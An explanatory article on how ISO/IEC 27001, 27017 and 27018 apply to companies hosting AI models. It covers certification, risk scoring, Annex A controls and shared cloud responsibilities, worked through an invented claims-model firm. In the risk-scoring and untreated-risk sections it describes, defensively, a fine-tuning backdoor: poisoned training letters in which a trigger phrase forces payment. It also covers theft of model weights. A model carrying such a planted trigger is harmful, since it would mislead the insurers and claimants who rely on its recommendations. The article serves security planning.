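# ISO/IEC 27001, 27017 and 27018 for AI and cloud model hosting

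## What is an information security management system, and who certifies one?

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The auditor examines the organisation's information security management system (ISMS), meaning the policies, roles, risk decisions and reviews by which it manages information security. AI companies display the result on their security pages, usually as "ISO 27001 certified", often beside two companion standards for cloud services, ISO/IEC 27017 and ISO/IEC 27018. The phrase does not mean that somebody tested a company's AI model and found it secure, though a buyer deciding whether to send contracts or patient records to a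 hosted model could easily read it that way.

Actual certificates refer to an organisation's management system. Bureau Veritas, an inspection and audit firm, certifies "the Management System of IBM Corporation" against the 2022 edition of the standard. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) for DIN, the German standards institute, attests that DIN "has established and applies an Information Security Management System". Both certificates state a scope, meaning the services, sites, people and systems that the ISMS covers. IBM's scope includes software, infrastructure, consulting and internal IT, while DIN's is limited to its digital platforms for managing standards. Both also refer to a Statement of Applicability, the document in which an organisation lists and justifies its security measures.

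### What the system does

In the standard, information security means preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can see the information, so a provider loses it if one customer's questions to an AI model appear in another customer's session. Integrity means that the information stays accurate and complete. An intruder damages it by altering a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Availability means that authorised users can get the information when they need it, which an outage prevents. None of the three properties concerns the quality of a model's answers, so a model that gives wrong medical advice while its weights are unaltered has not had a security failure in this sense.

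An ISMS is the set of processes an organisation uses to protect those properties continuously. Management first decides which parts of the business the system covers and who is responsible for it. Staff then work out what could go wrong, judge how likely and how serious each possibility is, and choose controls (measures that maintain or change a risk, such as an access rule or a log review). After that, the organisation must keep checking itself through measurements, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management, and correct any problems it finds. Suppose an internal audit at an AI company finds that three engineers who changed teams months ago can still open the storage that holds the model weights. Revoking their access fixes the immediate problem, but ISO/IEC 27001 also requires the company to ask why they kept that access, change the procedure if it was at fault, and later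 check that the change worked.

These obligations are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, and an organisation that claims conformity may not leave any of them out, as IEC (2022) states in its abstract of the current edition. IEC also describes the requirements as generic and meant for organisations of any type or size. The drawback is that a payroll bureau and a company training frontier AI models work to the same clauses, and each decides for itself how much risk it will accept.

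There is some dispute about how closely auditors examine the security itself, beyond the management system. The consultancy IsecT, in *ISO/IEC 27006-1* (2025), argues that certification auditors have only "a passing interest" in an organisation's risks and controls, enough to confirm that the ISMS is running, and largely assume that an organisation with a running ISMS manages its risks diligently. This may be slightly overstated, since auditors do look at controls in operation, but the rules for certifiers support the general point. IsecT quotes a note in those rules under which an organisation could be certified with none of its necessary controls taken from Annex A, the list of 93 reference controls in ISO/IEC 27001:2022.

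### Requirements and guidance

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements, which it words with "shall". For example, the organisation shall carry out internal audits at planned intervals. An auditor can check whether the organisation meets such a requirement and report a failure to conform. Most of the related standards give guidance, worded with "should". ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to implement the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27017 adds advice for those who run or use cloud services, and ISO/IEC 27018 adds advice for public cloud providers that handle personal data on a customer's behalf.

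A company can follow guidance closely, loosely or in part, so an auditor has no fixed threshold for failing it on a clause that says "should". Certification therefore depends on ISO/IEC 27001, and the two cloud standards, 27017 and 27018, are additions to an ISMS that already meets it. Providers nevertheless display 27017 and 27018 certificates alongside 27001 certificates, as though all three were of the same kind.

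### The chain behind a certificate

ISO writes the standard but "does not issue certificates" and has no control over the organisations that do (ISO, 2009). Certification bodies, which are audit firms such as Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, issue the certificates, and the organisation under audit chooses and pays them. No general rule stops a firm from becoming a certification body. According to IsecT, "literally anyone can issue certificates", so a company with poor security could conceivably buy one.

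Accreditation guards against this. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that a certification body is competent and impartial. The United Kingdom's is UKAS and Germany's is DAkkS. Accreditation bodies use two standards: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds rules for information security. ISO (2024) explains the need for the second by saying that "to trust the certificate, one must trust the certifier". ISO/IEC 27006-1 bars a certification body, for example, from carrying out a client's internal security audits and then certifying the same client.

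Certifiers had until 31 March 2026 to move to the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1. The changes that IAF (2024) listed included a new calculation of audit time, refined rules for remote audits and the removal of the numerical minimum for auditors' training and work experience. Without that minimum, ensuring that auditors are competent depends more on how well each accreditation body judges competence.

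Teams of peers in turn evaluate each accreditation body against ISO/IEC 17011, and regional groups in Europe, Africa, the Americas, the Arab region and Asia-Pacific organise much of the work. A body that passes can sign a multilateral recognition arrangement, whose signatories accept certificates issued under each other's accreditation. This arrangement allows a bank in Brazil to rely on an audit that a British-accredited firm carried out in California.

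The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement for certification bodies until it ceased operating on 1 January 2026, while a sister organisation, ILAC, ran one for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, took over the work of both, as IAF announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Certificates issued under the old arrangement keep their recognition. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) gives 1 January 2029, "or later if necessary", as the expected end of the old marks' use, so an IAF mark on a certificate from 2026 does not indicate a problem.

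A buyer can look up a certificate in IAF CertSearch, a public database that holds 2.7 million certificates of every status from 2,364 certification bodies, according to UNIDO's *Elevating Quality Infrastructure for Sustainable Development*. A match is good evidence that the certificate is real and that the certifier is accredited. A failed search proves much less, because certification bodies in Germany, for example, need not upload their data. DAkkS told them this in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, and warned that uploading might even breach accreditation law because the database stores the data outside the European Union. If a search fails, the buyer has to ask the provider for the certificate or check with the firm that issued it.

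### Editions and numbers

ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of BS 7799, which BSI, the British national standards body, published in 1995 as a code of practice. In 1998 BSI added a second part with requirements that an auditor could check. The first part later developed into ISO/IEC 27002, and ISO and IEC turned the second into ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. The division between guidance and requirements therefore predates both international standards, as does accredited certification, whose twenty-fifth year was 2024 according to BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (2024).

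A second edition of ISO/IEC 27001 followed in 2013 and a third in 2022. According to BSI, the third was mainly meant to realign the standard with ISO/IEC 27002, whose controls had just been reorganised. Organisations certified to the 2013 edition had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new one, according to *ISO 27001* (2026) by the compliance firm Bright Defense. A provider that still advertises ISO/IEC 27001:2013 therefore has either a lapsed certificate or an outdated web page. An older edition year means less for the cloud standards, because their current editions are so recent (July 2026 for ISO/IEC 27017 and August 2025 for ISO/IEC 27018) that many certificates still name the previous ones.

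Figures for the number of certificates usually come from the ISO Survey, which counts only accredited ones. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, covering 179,877 sites. ISO counted at least 9,246 certificates at the end of 2008 and reported 44,486 for 2020.

The long-run growth is real, but the year-to-year figures are unreliable. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates rose by 104 per cent, from 47,291. Over the same period, the count for ISO 45001, the standard for occupational health and safety, rose by 193 per cent, and it is unlikely that so many companies adopted that standard in one year. Certification bodies report voluntarily, and ISO has cautioned that their participation fluctuates. Much of the increase in ISO/IEC 27001 certificates probably consists of existing certificates that earlier surveys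 missed.

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, published in autumn 2026, reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers. The three largest standards each grew by roughly a tenth over 2024. If ISO/IEC 27001 grew at the same rate, its total has passed 100,000 certificates.

Only 4,260 of the certificates in the 2024 survey belong to organisations in the United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based. One likely reason is that American buyers more often ask for a SOC 2 report. In this report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Many AI providers offer both a certificate and a SOC 2 report.

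### The parts of a hosted model

The assets an AI company's ISMS has to protect depend on how the company builds and serves its models. Companies train models on a cluster, a large group of linked servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the arithmetic of machine learning in parallel. The cluster runs the training code on the training data and produces the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's knowledge or consent. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

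To serve customers, the company loads the weights onto additional GPU servers, which perform inference, meaning they run the finished model on new input. Customers reach these servers through an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts requests. The application programming interface (API) defines what a request must contain and what comes back, so a customer's software can use the model automatically. Each customer proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who steals the key can send requests as that customer.

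The input is the prompt, which may be a single question or a question with a whole personnel file attached. The servers hold it in memory while they compute the answer. They usually also log which account sent the request, when, how long it took and, depending on the provider's settings, the full text of the prompt and answer. These logs help the provider find faults and detect abuse, but they may also keep a document on the provider's disks for weeks when the model used it for only a few seconds.

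Some customers also pay for fine-tuning, in which the provider continues a model's training on the customer's own examples, such as past letters to clients. This produces a new set of weights or a small file of adjustments to the old set. Either can retain traces of the examples, so deleting the original letters may not remove all of the customer's data from the provider's systems.

Many AI companies own few of the machines they use and rent GPUs from a cloud company. They are then both a cloud service customer of the company that owns the hardware and a cloud service provider to their own buyers. The cloud company's ISMS can cover the buildings, the hardware and the separation between tenants. Decisions about which of the AI company's employees may read prompts or copy weights belong in the AI company's own ISMS. Each firm may hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers only that firm's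 share of these responsibilities. A buyer can also download a model with published weights and run it on rented GPUs without using an AI company's service. The buyer's own ISMS would then need to cover access to the prompts, the logs and any fine-tuned weights.

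## How does ISO/IEC 27001 turn a risk into a control?

Under ISO/IEC 27001, each company chooses controls to match its own assessment of the risks. The standard has no list of measures that every company hosting an AI model must take, so two companies that run the same model on the same kind of GPU can both follow it correctly and have quite different protection. Clauses 4 to 10 set out the procedure, which uses Annex A at a single step.

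Larkfield, a firm invented for this example, has 40 employees and sells insurers a model that reads claim letters and recommends whether to pay. The firm downloaded a model with published weights, fine-tuned it on 60,000 old letters from its customers, and serves the result from GPUs it rents from a cloud company.

### Context and leadership

Clause 4 of the current text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), requires Larkfield to determine which circumstances affect its ISMS, who has a stake in it, what those parties require, and which of their requirements the ISMS will address. For example, customers' contracts might forbid Larkfield to store letters abroad. Larkfield then decides how wide the ISMS's scope will be, and must consider its dependencies on other organisations, here mainly the cloud company.

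Clause 5 requires top management, here Larkfield's directors, to adopt a security policy and provide money and staff. They must also assign responsibility for keeping the ISMS in line with the standard and for reporting to them on how well it performs. In a firm of 40 people, one person may well do both.

### Scoring the risks

Clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, requires Larkfield to set its criteria, including the level of risk it will accept, before it looks at any particular risk. Its method must give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when assessments are repeated. Its staff then identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope, and name an owner for each risk. They assess each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, determine its level, compare that level with the criteria and rank the risks for treatment.

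The clause doesn't prescribe a scale, but firms can borrow one from ISO/IEC 27005, the companion guidance on risk. Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand edition, has sample scales for likelihood and consequence. It also describes two ways of finding risks, one that starts from events and one that starts from assets. Larkfield starts from assets, so its staff go through the weights, the training letters, the logs and so on, and ask what could happen to each.

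Larkfield scores likelihood from 1 (less than once in 30 years) to 5 (every year) and impact from 1 (a loss under £10,000) to 5 (over £1 million), and multiplies the two. Its directors accept any risk that scores 8 or less, which takes in 14 of the 25 squares on the grid. Anything higher needs treatment. Three risks come out above the line:

- **Weights copied from storage.** An intruder with an engineer's stolen password could download the fine-tuned weights. A rival could then run Larkfield's product, and the weights may retain traces of customers' letters. Likelihood 3, impact 5, score 15.
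- **Prompts leaking through logs.** The servers write every claim letter in full to a log that 25 employees and an outside support firm can search. Likelihood 4, impact 3, score 12.
- **Poisoned fine-tuning data.** Somebody at the contractor that labels the training letters could plant a few hundred in which an odd phrase always leads to payment. Likelihood 2, impact 5, score 10.

The ranking depends on whether a firm multiplies or adds its scores. Multiplying puts Larkfield's logs ahead of the poisoned data, while adding would have tied them at 7. Multiplying also gives a yearly nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5), which some risk managers dislike. Clause 6.1.2 allows either method if the firm applies it consistently.

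Larkfield's impact scale measures losses to Larkfield. This fits ISO/IEC 27006-1, the rules for certification bodies, which defines information security risk in terms of harm to "an organization". If the model wrongly refuses a claimant, Larkfield scores the harm only by how much money the complaint costs the firm. Larkfield could add a second scale for harm to other people, and a customer might push for one in its contract, but clause 6.1.2 does not require it.

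### Four ways to treat a risk

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. ISO's definition has seven options, including taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, but practitioners usually work with four. *Risk Treatment and Security Controls*, a guide from Estonia's e-Governance Academy (eGA), calls them modification, avoidance, sharing and retention, following the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005. *ISO 27001 risk assessment and treatment* (2022), from the Australian employment department (DEWR), illustrates them with a building that might burn down. The owner can reduce the risk with an alarm and sprinklers, avoid it by rebuilding with a material that does not burn, share it by buying insurance, or retain it by accepting the possible loss.

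As DEWR points out, insurance does not make a fire less likely. It does not make the theft of model weights less likely either, and although a payout would help Larkfield's finances, the thief would still have the model. Larkfield buys a policy anyway, but does not lower its risk scores to account for it.

Larkfield chooses to reduce the risk to the weights. It cuts the number of engineers who can open the storage from 15 to four and makes them log in with hardware keys, which it estimates lowers the likelihood from 3 to 2. The resulting score of 10 is still too high, so Larkfield also limits how much data can leave the storage servers in a day and puts the likelihood at 1. Its own staff chose that figure and have little experience of thefts to test it against. It is also unclear whether such limits would stop a skilled attacker.

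Larkfield mainly avoids the risk from its logs by no longer recording the text of letters unless a request fails. For failed requests, it reduces the risk by masking names and policy numbers and deleting the text after seven days.

No ready-made control fits the poisoned data well, so Larkfield writes its own. Two people approve each batch of training letters and record where it came from. Before release, staff test every new model on 2,000 claims with known answers, and they keep the previous weights so they can restore them within an hour. Larkfield leaves the likelihood at 2, since nobody can read 60,000 letters closely and the test claims would probably not contain the attacker's phrase. It lowers the impact to 3, because it could withdraw the model soon after an insurer noticed strange payments.

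| Risk | Before treatment | Treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied from storage | 3 × 5 = 15 | Reduce | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Prompts leaking through logs | 4 × 3 = 12 | Mostly avoid, reduce the rest | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 2 × 5 = 10 | Reduce | 2 × 3 = 6 |

### Annex A as a checklist

Larkfield opens Annex A only after it has chosen its controls. Clause 6.1.3 requires it to compare them with those in the annex and verify that it has omitted nothing necessary. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition. The drafters merged 56 old controls into 24, added 11 new ones and sorted the whole list into four themes.

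The 37 organisational controls (5.1 to 5.37) are mostly about rules and relationships. Control 5.9 calls for an inventory of information and related assets, with an owner for each. An AI firm needs to decide what to list, because training produces many intermediate copies of a model and any of them may be worth stealing. Controls 5.19 to 5.23 cover suppliers. A firm has to manage risks from its suppliers and from further up the technology supply chain, write security into supplier contracts, monitor changes in suppliers' services, and have a process for acquiring, using and leaving cloud services. Larkfield's suppliers include the cloud company, the labelling contractor and, arguably, whoever published the original model.

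The eight people controls (6.1 to 6.8) include background checks, confidentiality agreements and duties that continue after somebody leaves. The 14 physical controls (7.1 to 7.14) range from site perimeters to the wiping of discarded disks. Larkfield's cloud company does most of the work on the physical controls, but Larkfield still has to look after its own office and laptops.

The 34 technological controls (8.1 to 8.34) are the most directly relevant to a hosted model. They include restricting access to information (8.3), deleting it when the firm no longer needs it (8.10), preventing data leakage (8.12), logging (8.15) and monitoring systems for anomalous behaviour (8.16). Controls 8.25 to 8.34 deal largely with how a firm develops, tests and changes software. They apply fairly easily to the code of a training pipeline, but how far they apply to the training data is open to interpretation.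 No control in the annex mentions training data or model weights.

Each control is a sentence or two long. Control 8.12 requires a firm to apply leakage prevention measures to any systems that process, store or transmit sensitive information, but it doesn't specify which measures. A filter on email attachments and Larkfield's cap on outgoing data would both qualify, though only the cap would hinder somebody copying the model weights.

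During the comparison, Larkfield's staff read control 5.23 and realise that they have no plan for removing the weights from the cloud company's storage if they change provider, so they add one.

### The Statement of Applicability

Larkfield then writes its Statement of Applicability (SoA). This must contain the necessary controls, the justification for including them, whether the firm has implemented them, and the justification for excluding any Annex A control. A few of Larkfield's lines look like this:

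| Control | Necessary? | Justification | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.23 Use of cloud services | Yes | Larkfield rents its GPUs and storage | Yes |
| 8.3 Information access restriction | Yes | Weights copied from storage | Yes |
| 8.10 Information deletion | Yes | Prompts leaking through logs | Yes |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | Weights copied from storage | No, due in March |
| LK-1 Approval and testing of training data (own control) | Yes | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Yes |
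| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | Employees write all the software | – |

The SoA can list a control before it exists, as the line for 8.12 shows. The risk to the weights stays at 10 until March, and the 5 in Larkfield's register is a forecast. An auditor would probably accept this if the risk treatment plan gives a date and the owner has accepted the higher risk in the meantime. The plan is a separate document in which the firm sets out who will implement each control, by when and with what budget, as DEWR explains. Each risk owner has to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

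The standard does not require an SoA to include risk scores or describe how a control works, so a customer who reads Larkfield's entry for control 8.12 cannot tell whether the company caps outgoing data or filters email.

A certificate also identifies the version of the SoA it relates to. IsecT complains in *ISO/IEC 27006-1* that this discourages firms from updating the document when they identify new risks. The *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025), in which Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, restates the rules for certification bodies as questions, does not require a new certificate for a change that leaves the coverage of the controls the same. In the most important case here, a firm adding its first control against poisoned data, the coverage would presumably change, so this exception would not apply.

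### Operation, checking and correction

The rest of clause 6 requires security objectives, measurable where practicable, and requires that changes to the ISMS be planned. Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. The competence requirement is relevant to an AI firm because the people who assess the risks to a training pipeline need enough education, training or experience to do it.

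Under clause 8, Larkfield carries out the treatment plan and controls the outside services its ISMS relies on. It must also repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed or occurs. The clause does not define "significant". Larkfield moves to a newer base model every few months, so it will reassess its risks several times a year if it treats each move as significant. If it treats the moves as routine updates, its annual assessment may describe a model it no longer runs.

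Clause 9 requires three kinds of checks. Larkfield decides what to measure, how and when to measure it, and who does so, using methods that should give comparable and reproducible results. It runs internal audits with impartial auditors to check whether the ISMS meets the standard and the firm's own rules. The directors then review the system at planned intervals. They must consider audit results, trends in measurements and failures, the state of the treatment plan and changes in what interested parties need, and record their decisions.

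Suppose an internal audit in June finds that one group of servers has been keeping the text of failed requests for 90 days instead of seven. Under Clause 10, this is a nonconformity. Larkfield has to correct the cause, an outdated configuration file, and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Its engineers find two more groups of servers built from that file. The finding also affects the risk assessment, because the score of 4 for leaking logs assumed deletion after seven days. If Larkfield doesn't review its scores after findings like this, it will report less risk than it has.

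### How a firm can leave poisoning untreated

Suppose that nobody at Larkfield had thought of poisoned data. Clause 6.1.2 requires the firm to identify risks to the integrity of information within its scope, which includes the training letters, so the omission is arguably a failure to conform. But the standard has no catalogue of threats to check an assessment against. The comparison with Annex A would be unlikely to reveal the gap, because most of the controls govern who can reach data and few concern what a model learns from it. Larkfield's documents would look complete, since every risk in the register would have an owner, a score, a treatment and a matching line in the SoA.

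The auditor is the main safeguard. HKAS requires audit teams to have the client demonstrate that its risk assessment is "relevant and adequate", and to check that the controls, the SoA and the results of the assessment correspond. The team must also collectively have knowledge of the current technology. An auditor who has worked with machine learning would very likely ask where the training letters come from and could raise a nonconformity based on the answer, but one whose other clients are law firms and payroll bureaus might not think to ask. Checking for correspondence would not reveal a risk that is missing from the register, because there would be nothing to compare.

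A firm that does list the risk can still choose to retain it. If Larkfield's directors had set the threshold at 10 instead of 8, poisoned data would have needed no treatment, though the weights and the logs still would. That change exempts only three more of the grid's 25 squares. The risk's owner could also have rated the impact at 4, giving a score of 8, which needed no treatment under the original threshold. If Larkfield's criteria allowed exceptions, the owner could have accepted the full 10 in writing. ISO counts "retaining the risk by informed choice" as a treatment, and clause 6.1.3 requires the acceptance to come from the risk owner, who works for the firm.

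Auditors must establish that the firm's risk assessment procedures are sound and properly applied, so they could object to a score that somebody has obviously lowered to keep a risk below the acceptance threshold. But for an attack the firm has never suffered, an impact score of 4 is about as easy to defend as a 5. In all these cases, Larkfield could obtain the same certificate as a firm that tests every batch of training data.

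### Certification without any Annex A controls

An organisation can also choose its own controls. ISO/IEC 27006-1 notes that an organisation can earn certification even if none of its necessary controls come from Annex A. Clause 6.1.3 allows an organisation to design its controls or take them from any source, but requires it to compare them with Annex A and justify leaving out any control listed there. An organisation that uses none of the Annex A controls can meet this requirement by soundly justifying all 93 exclusions.

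Many people who work with the standard find it hard to believe that the Annex A controls are not mandatory, partly because the annex is labelled "normative" and every control in it contains the word "shall". Hinson (2025), writing for IsecT in *Smarten-up your ISO 27001 SoA with custom controls*, considers two interpretations. Either the annex's controls are necessary but perhaps insufficient, or the annex is a checklist for catching common controls that an organisation has overlooked. Hinson chooses the second, because an organisation could not determine its own necessary controls if the standard had already done so. The drafting history supports this interpretation. ISO/IEC's redline version, which marks the changes between editions, shows that the "comprehensive list" of 2013 became a list of "possible" controls in 2022.

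The note helps AI companies in one way, because they can write a control themselves instead of waiting for a committee to do it. Larkfield's LK-1 has the same standing in its ISMS as any control from the annex. The firm could also have taken a control from a published set. Cloud Security Alliance's *Let's Go Back to the Basics* suggests its own Cloud Controls Matrix or NIST 800-53, the United States government's catalogue of security controls. Watkins (2024), who co-edited the certification rules, explains in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* that certificates can refer to such outside sets without implying conformity to them. HKAS adds that the certification documents must state that the control sets serve only as a reference for what the firm included or excluded, and that the auditors did not use them to assess conformity.

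The same note means that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate guarantees no minimum set of controls. For example, control 5.1 as worded in Annex A gives an auditor seven points to check about security policies, such as whether management approved them and whether staff acknowledged them. Hinson proposes, as good practice, replacing it with a statement that the policies are available on the company intranet. The firm may still do everything else, but the auditor can hold it only to that statement. Hinson argues that custom controls help management focus on the firm's actual risks instead of ambiguous wording, and for a conscientious firm he is probably right. But a less conscientious firm could word LK-1 as "a manager approves each batch of training data" and pass the audit even if the manager signed without opening the file.

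The firm still has to show that its assessment is adequate, and under HKAS's checklist, auditors look at whether the controls it claims are in place and "effective as a whole". Habit probably constrains firms as much as the rules do. In *That risky Annex A*, IsecT lists, with some comic exaggeration, what nervous clients fear from an auditor who meets an unusual SoA, from mild shock to a stubborn insistence that certain Annex A controls must apply. Firms with such fears have good reason to adopt most of the annex whether or not their risks call for it. As a result, many certified firms have a fairly similar baseline of general security controls, but auditors have no comparable habit of expecting a control on training data.

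## What does ISO/IEC 27017 add for cloud services that run AI models?

AI firms need ISO/IEC 27017 mainly for its guidance on dividing security work with other firms. Larkfield's fine-tuned weights are stored on another company's disks, so several controls in its Statement of Applicability work only if that company does its share of the security work. ISO/IEC 27001 requires Larkfield to manage this dependency but gives little detail on how. ISO/IEC 27017 provides much of that detail, but it does little about the lack of controls on training data. None of the 97 control titles in its 2026 edition mentions AI, model weights or training data.

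### Two columns of advice

The standard follows the order and numbering of the controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022. If a control needs no special treatment in the cloud, the entry refers the reader to ISO/IEC 27002. Otherwise, it adds a table with one column for the cloud service customer and another for the cloud service provider. ISO/IEC explain in the final draft of March 2026 that some tables give both the same advice.

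Control 5.1, on security policies, is a typical entry. The customer should write a policy on its use of cloud services, considering among other things that the provider may be able to access the stored information, that other customers' programs may run on the same equipment, and in which countries the provider may process data, even temporarily. The provider should write rules for running the service that cover the isolation of customers from each other, its employees' access to customer data, and how it tells customers about breaches.

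In the 2025 draft, the provider's rules were meant to support its own security policy, but in the final draft they support the customer's security. The change matters because a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 may count only harm to the firm that carries it out, as Larkfield's does. If Larkfield follows the advice on 5.1, it also has to consider the harm to an insurer whose claim letters leak, even when the leak would do Larkfield little harm.

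Larkfield is both a customer and a provider, so it has to read both columns. For 5.1, it would write a policy on its rented GPUs and separate rules for the service it sells. ISO/IEC advise firms in this position to consider which controls apply in each role.

Customers often cannot change a provider's settings, so they may need to add their own controls. For example, if a model provider keeps prompts for 30 days and offers no shorter period, an insurer could remove names and policy numbers from its letters before sending them to the provider.

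### The 2015 and 2026 editions

The first edition followed the 2013 version of ISO/IEC 27002. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 27017* gives the usual count of 37 existing controls with added cloud guidance and seven new controls. The new controls covered shared responsibilities, the return and removal of a customer's assets when a contract ends, the separation of customers' virtual environments, the secure set-up of virtual machines, administrators' procedures, monitoring by customers, and consistency between virtual and physical networks.

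The 2026 edition has four added controls instead of seven. Those on shared responsibilities (5.38) and separation (8.35) keep their 2015 titles, and the two new ones cover cloud service partners (5.39) and unauthorised use of cloud services (8.36). The drop from seven to four doesn't mean that providers have less to do. Cloudaware's *ISO/IEC 27017:2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells cloud management software, explains that several of the old topics now come under ordinary ISO/IEC 27002 controls. For example, the removal of customers' assets fits under 5.11 (return of assets), and virtual machine set-up under 8.9 (configuration management).

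Control numbers in a Statement of Applicability can show which standard a control comes from. In Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the 5.x controls end at 5.37 and the 8.x controls end at 8.34, so an entry for 5.38 or 8.35 probably comes from ISO/IEC 27017:2026. Three-part codes that begin with "CLD", such as CLD.9.5.1, come from the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27017.

The 2015 wording will remain relevant for some time. When Cloudaware checked the public compliance pages of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud on 18 August 2026, all three still referred to that edition. It is also easier to obtain. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the same text as Recommendation X.1631, and anyone can read the 2015 version in its collection of cloud standards, *Cloud computing*. ITU approved the new version in December 2025 but restricts it to its members,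 while ISO sells its edition for 196 Swiss francs.

### Shared roles and responsibilities (5.38)

Under the 2015 version of this control, the customer and provider should assign security responsibilities to named parties, document them and carry them out. The provider should explain what it does to secure the service and what it expects the customer to do. The allocation depends on the kind of service, since a customer who only sends requests to a service cannot patch its operating system. ITU recommends determining, for each control, which party is better placed to implement it.

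Instead of running its own model on rented GPUs, Larkfield could send claim letters to a managed endpoint, where another company runs a model of its own. Or it could upload its training letters to a provider's platform, which would fine-tune a model and host the result. A typical division of the work looks like this, although a contract can change any part of it:

| | Renting GPUs | Calling a managed endpoint | Fine-tuning on a provider's platform |
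|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Larkfield controls access; the provider protects the hardware | Provider | Provider stores them; Larkfield decides who may use or delete its tuned version |
| **Prompts** | Larkfield | Larkfield decides what to send; the provider protects it on arrival | As for an endpoint, and the same for training letters |
| **Access keys** | Larkfield, for its cloud account and for the keys it gives to insurers | Provider issues and checks them; Larkfield stores and replaces them | As for an endpoint; Larkfield also limits who can start training |
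| **Patches** | Larkfield for the operating system and model software; the provider for firmware and virtualisation | Provider, except for Larkfield's own application | Provider, except for any training code that Larkfield supplies |
| **Logs** | Larkfield for prompts and access to weights; the provider for its own employees' access | Provider records requests; Larkfield reviews its own usage | Provider records requests and training runs; Larkfield reviews its own |

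Larkfield has the most work when it rents GPUs, but it can check most of that work itself. When it uses an endpoint, it has to trust the provider about nearly everything that happens to a letter after it arrives. Larkfield is partly responsible for access keys in every column, because no provider can stop an engineer from pasting a key into a public code repository.

Providers publish general descriptions of how they share responsibility with customers. Cloudaware argues that these rarely specify who does a particular task, and recommends a separate table for each service, with evidence that each party has done its part. For an endpoint, Larkfield might want to know who would notice if traffic on one of its keys jumped to a hundred times the usual level. The provider has the data to detect the jump, but only Larkfield knows whether it has just signed a large customer who could explain it.

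Unclear responsibilities can also lead to data loss. ITU warns that a provider and its customer may each assume the other is making backups. Rented GPU servers often have fast local disks that the provider wipes when the rental ends. If Larkfield's engineers leave the only copy of a new model on such a disk, they could lose weeks of work without either company breaking its own rules.

The party responsible for a task can differ from the party accountable for its consequences. According to ITU, the customer is accountable for its decision to use the service, and the provider for the security it has stated in the agreement. *Cloud Computing Shared Security Models* (2019), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the stronger claim that ownership of any risk "remains firmly with the Consumer". If Larkfield's endpoint provider leaked claim letters, the insurers would complain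 to Larkfield first, even if the table assigned the protection of those letters to the provider.

### Agreement on the role of a cloud service partner (5.39)

A cloud service partner is a company that supports the work of a provider, a customer or both. Examples in an ISO/IEC technical report (ISO, 2020) include partners that resell cloud services, manage a customer's use of them or help a provider deliver them. The outside support firm that can search Larkfield's logs and a reseller that offers Larkfield's model to small insurers are both arguably partners.

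Control 5.39 covers the agreement on what such a partner does. Cloudaware suggests recording the partner's function and authority, its security tasks, the evidence it must supply, its duties after an incident, and when responsibility returns to the customer or provider. Larkfield could write that the support firm's employees may read failed requests through named accounts, that the firm must report any suspected leak within a day, and that its access ends with the contract. Without such an agreement, Larkfield's engineers might assume that the support firm reviews the access logs for its own accounts, while the firm might not know it is expected to.

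The control partly answers an old objection. Hinson, in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27017*, calls the standard's view of cloud relationships "unrealistically simplistic" because it treats them as dealings between one provider and one customer. In practice, several suppliers combine to serve many clients, and the arrangements keep changing. Hinson made this objection to the 2015 edition and repeated it in August 2026, so he evidently does not think the revision dealt with it.

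He is slightly too harsh. The 2015 edition already advised a provider to agree on responsibilities with its customers and with its own cloud providers and suppliers, and the new edition has a passage on supply chains. But both editions treat a chain as a series of pairs, and 5.39 mostly adds another kind of party to make an agreement with. Neither edition requires anyone to document how the whole chain works.

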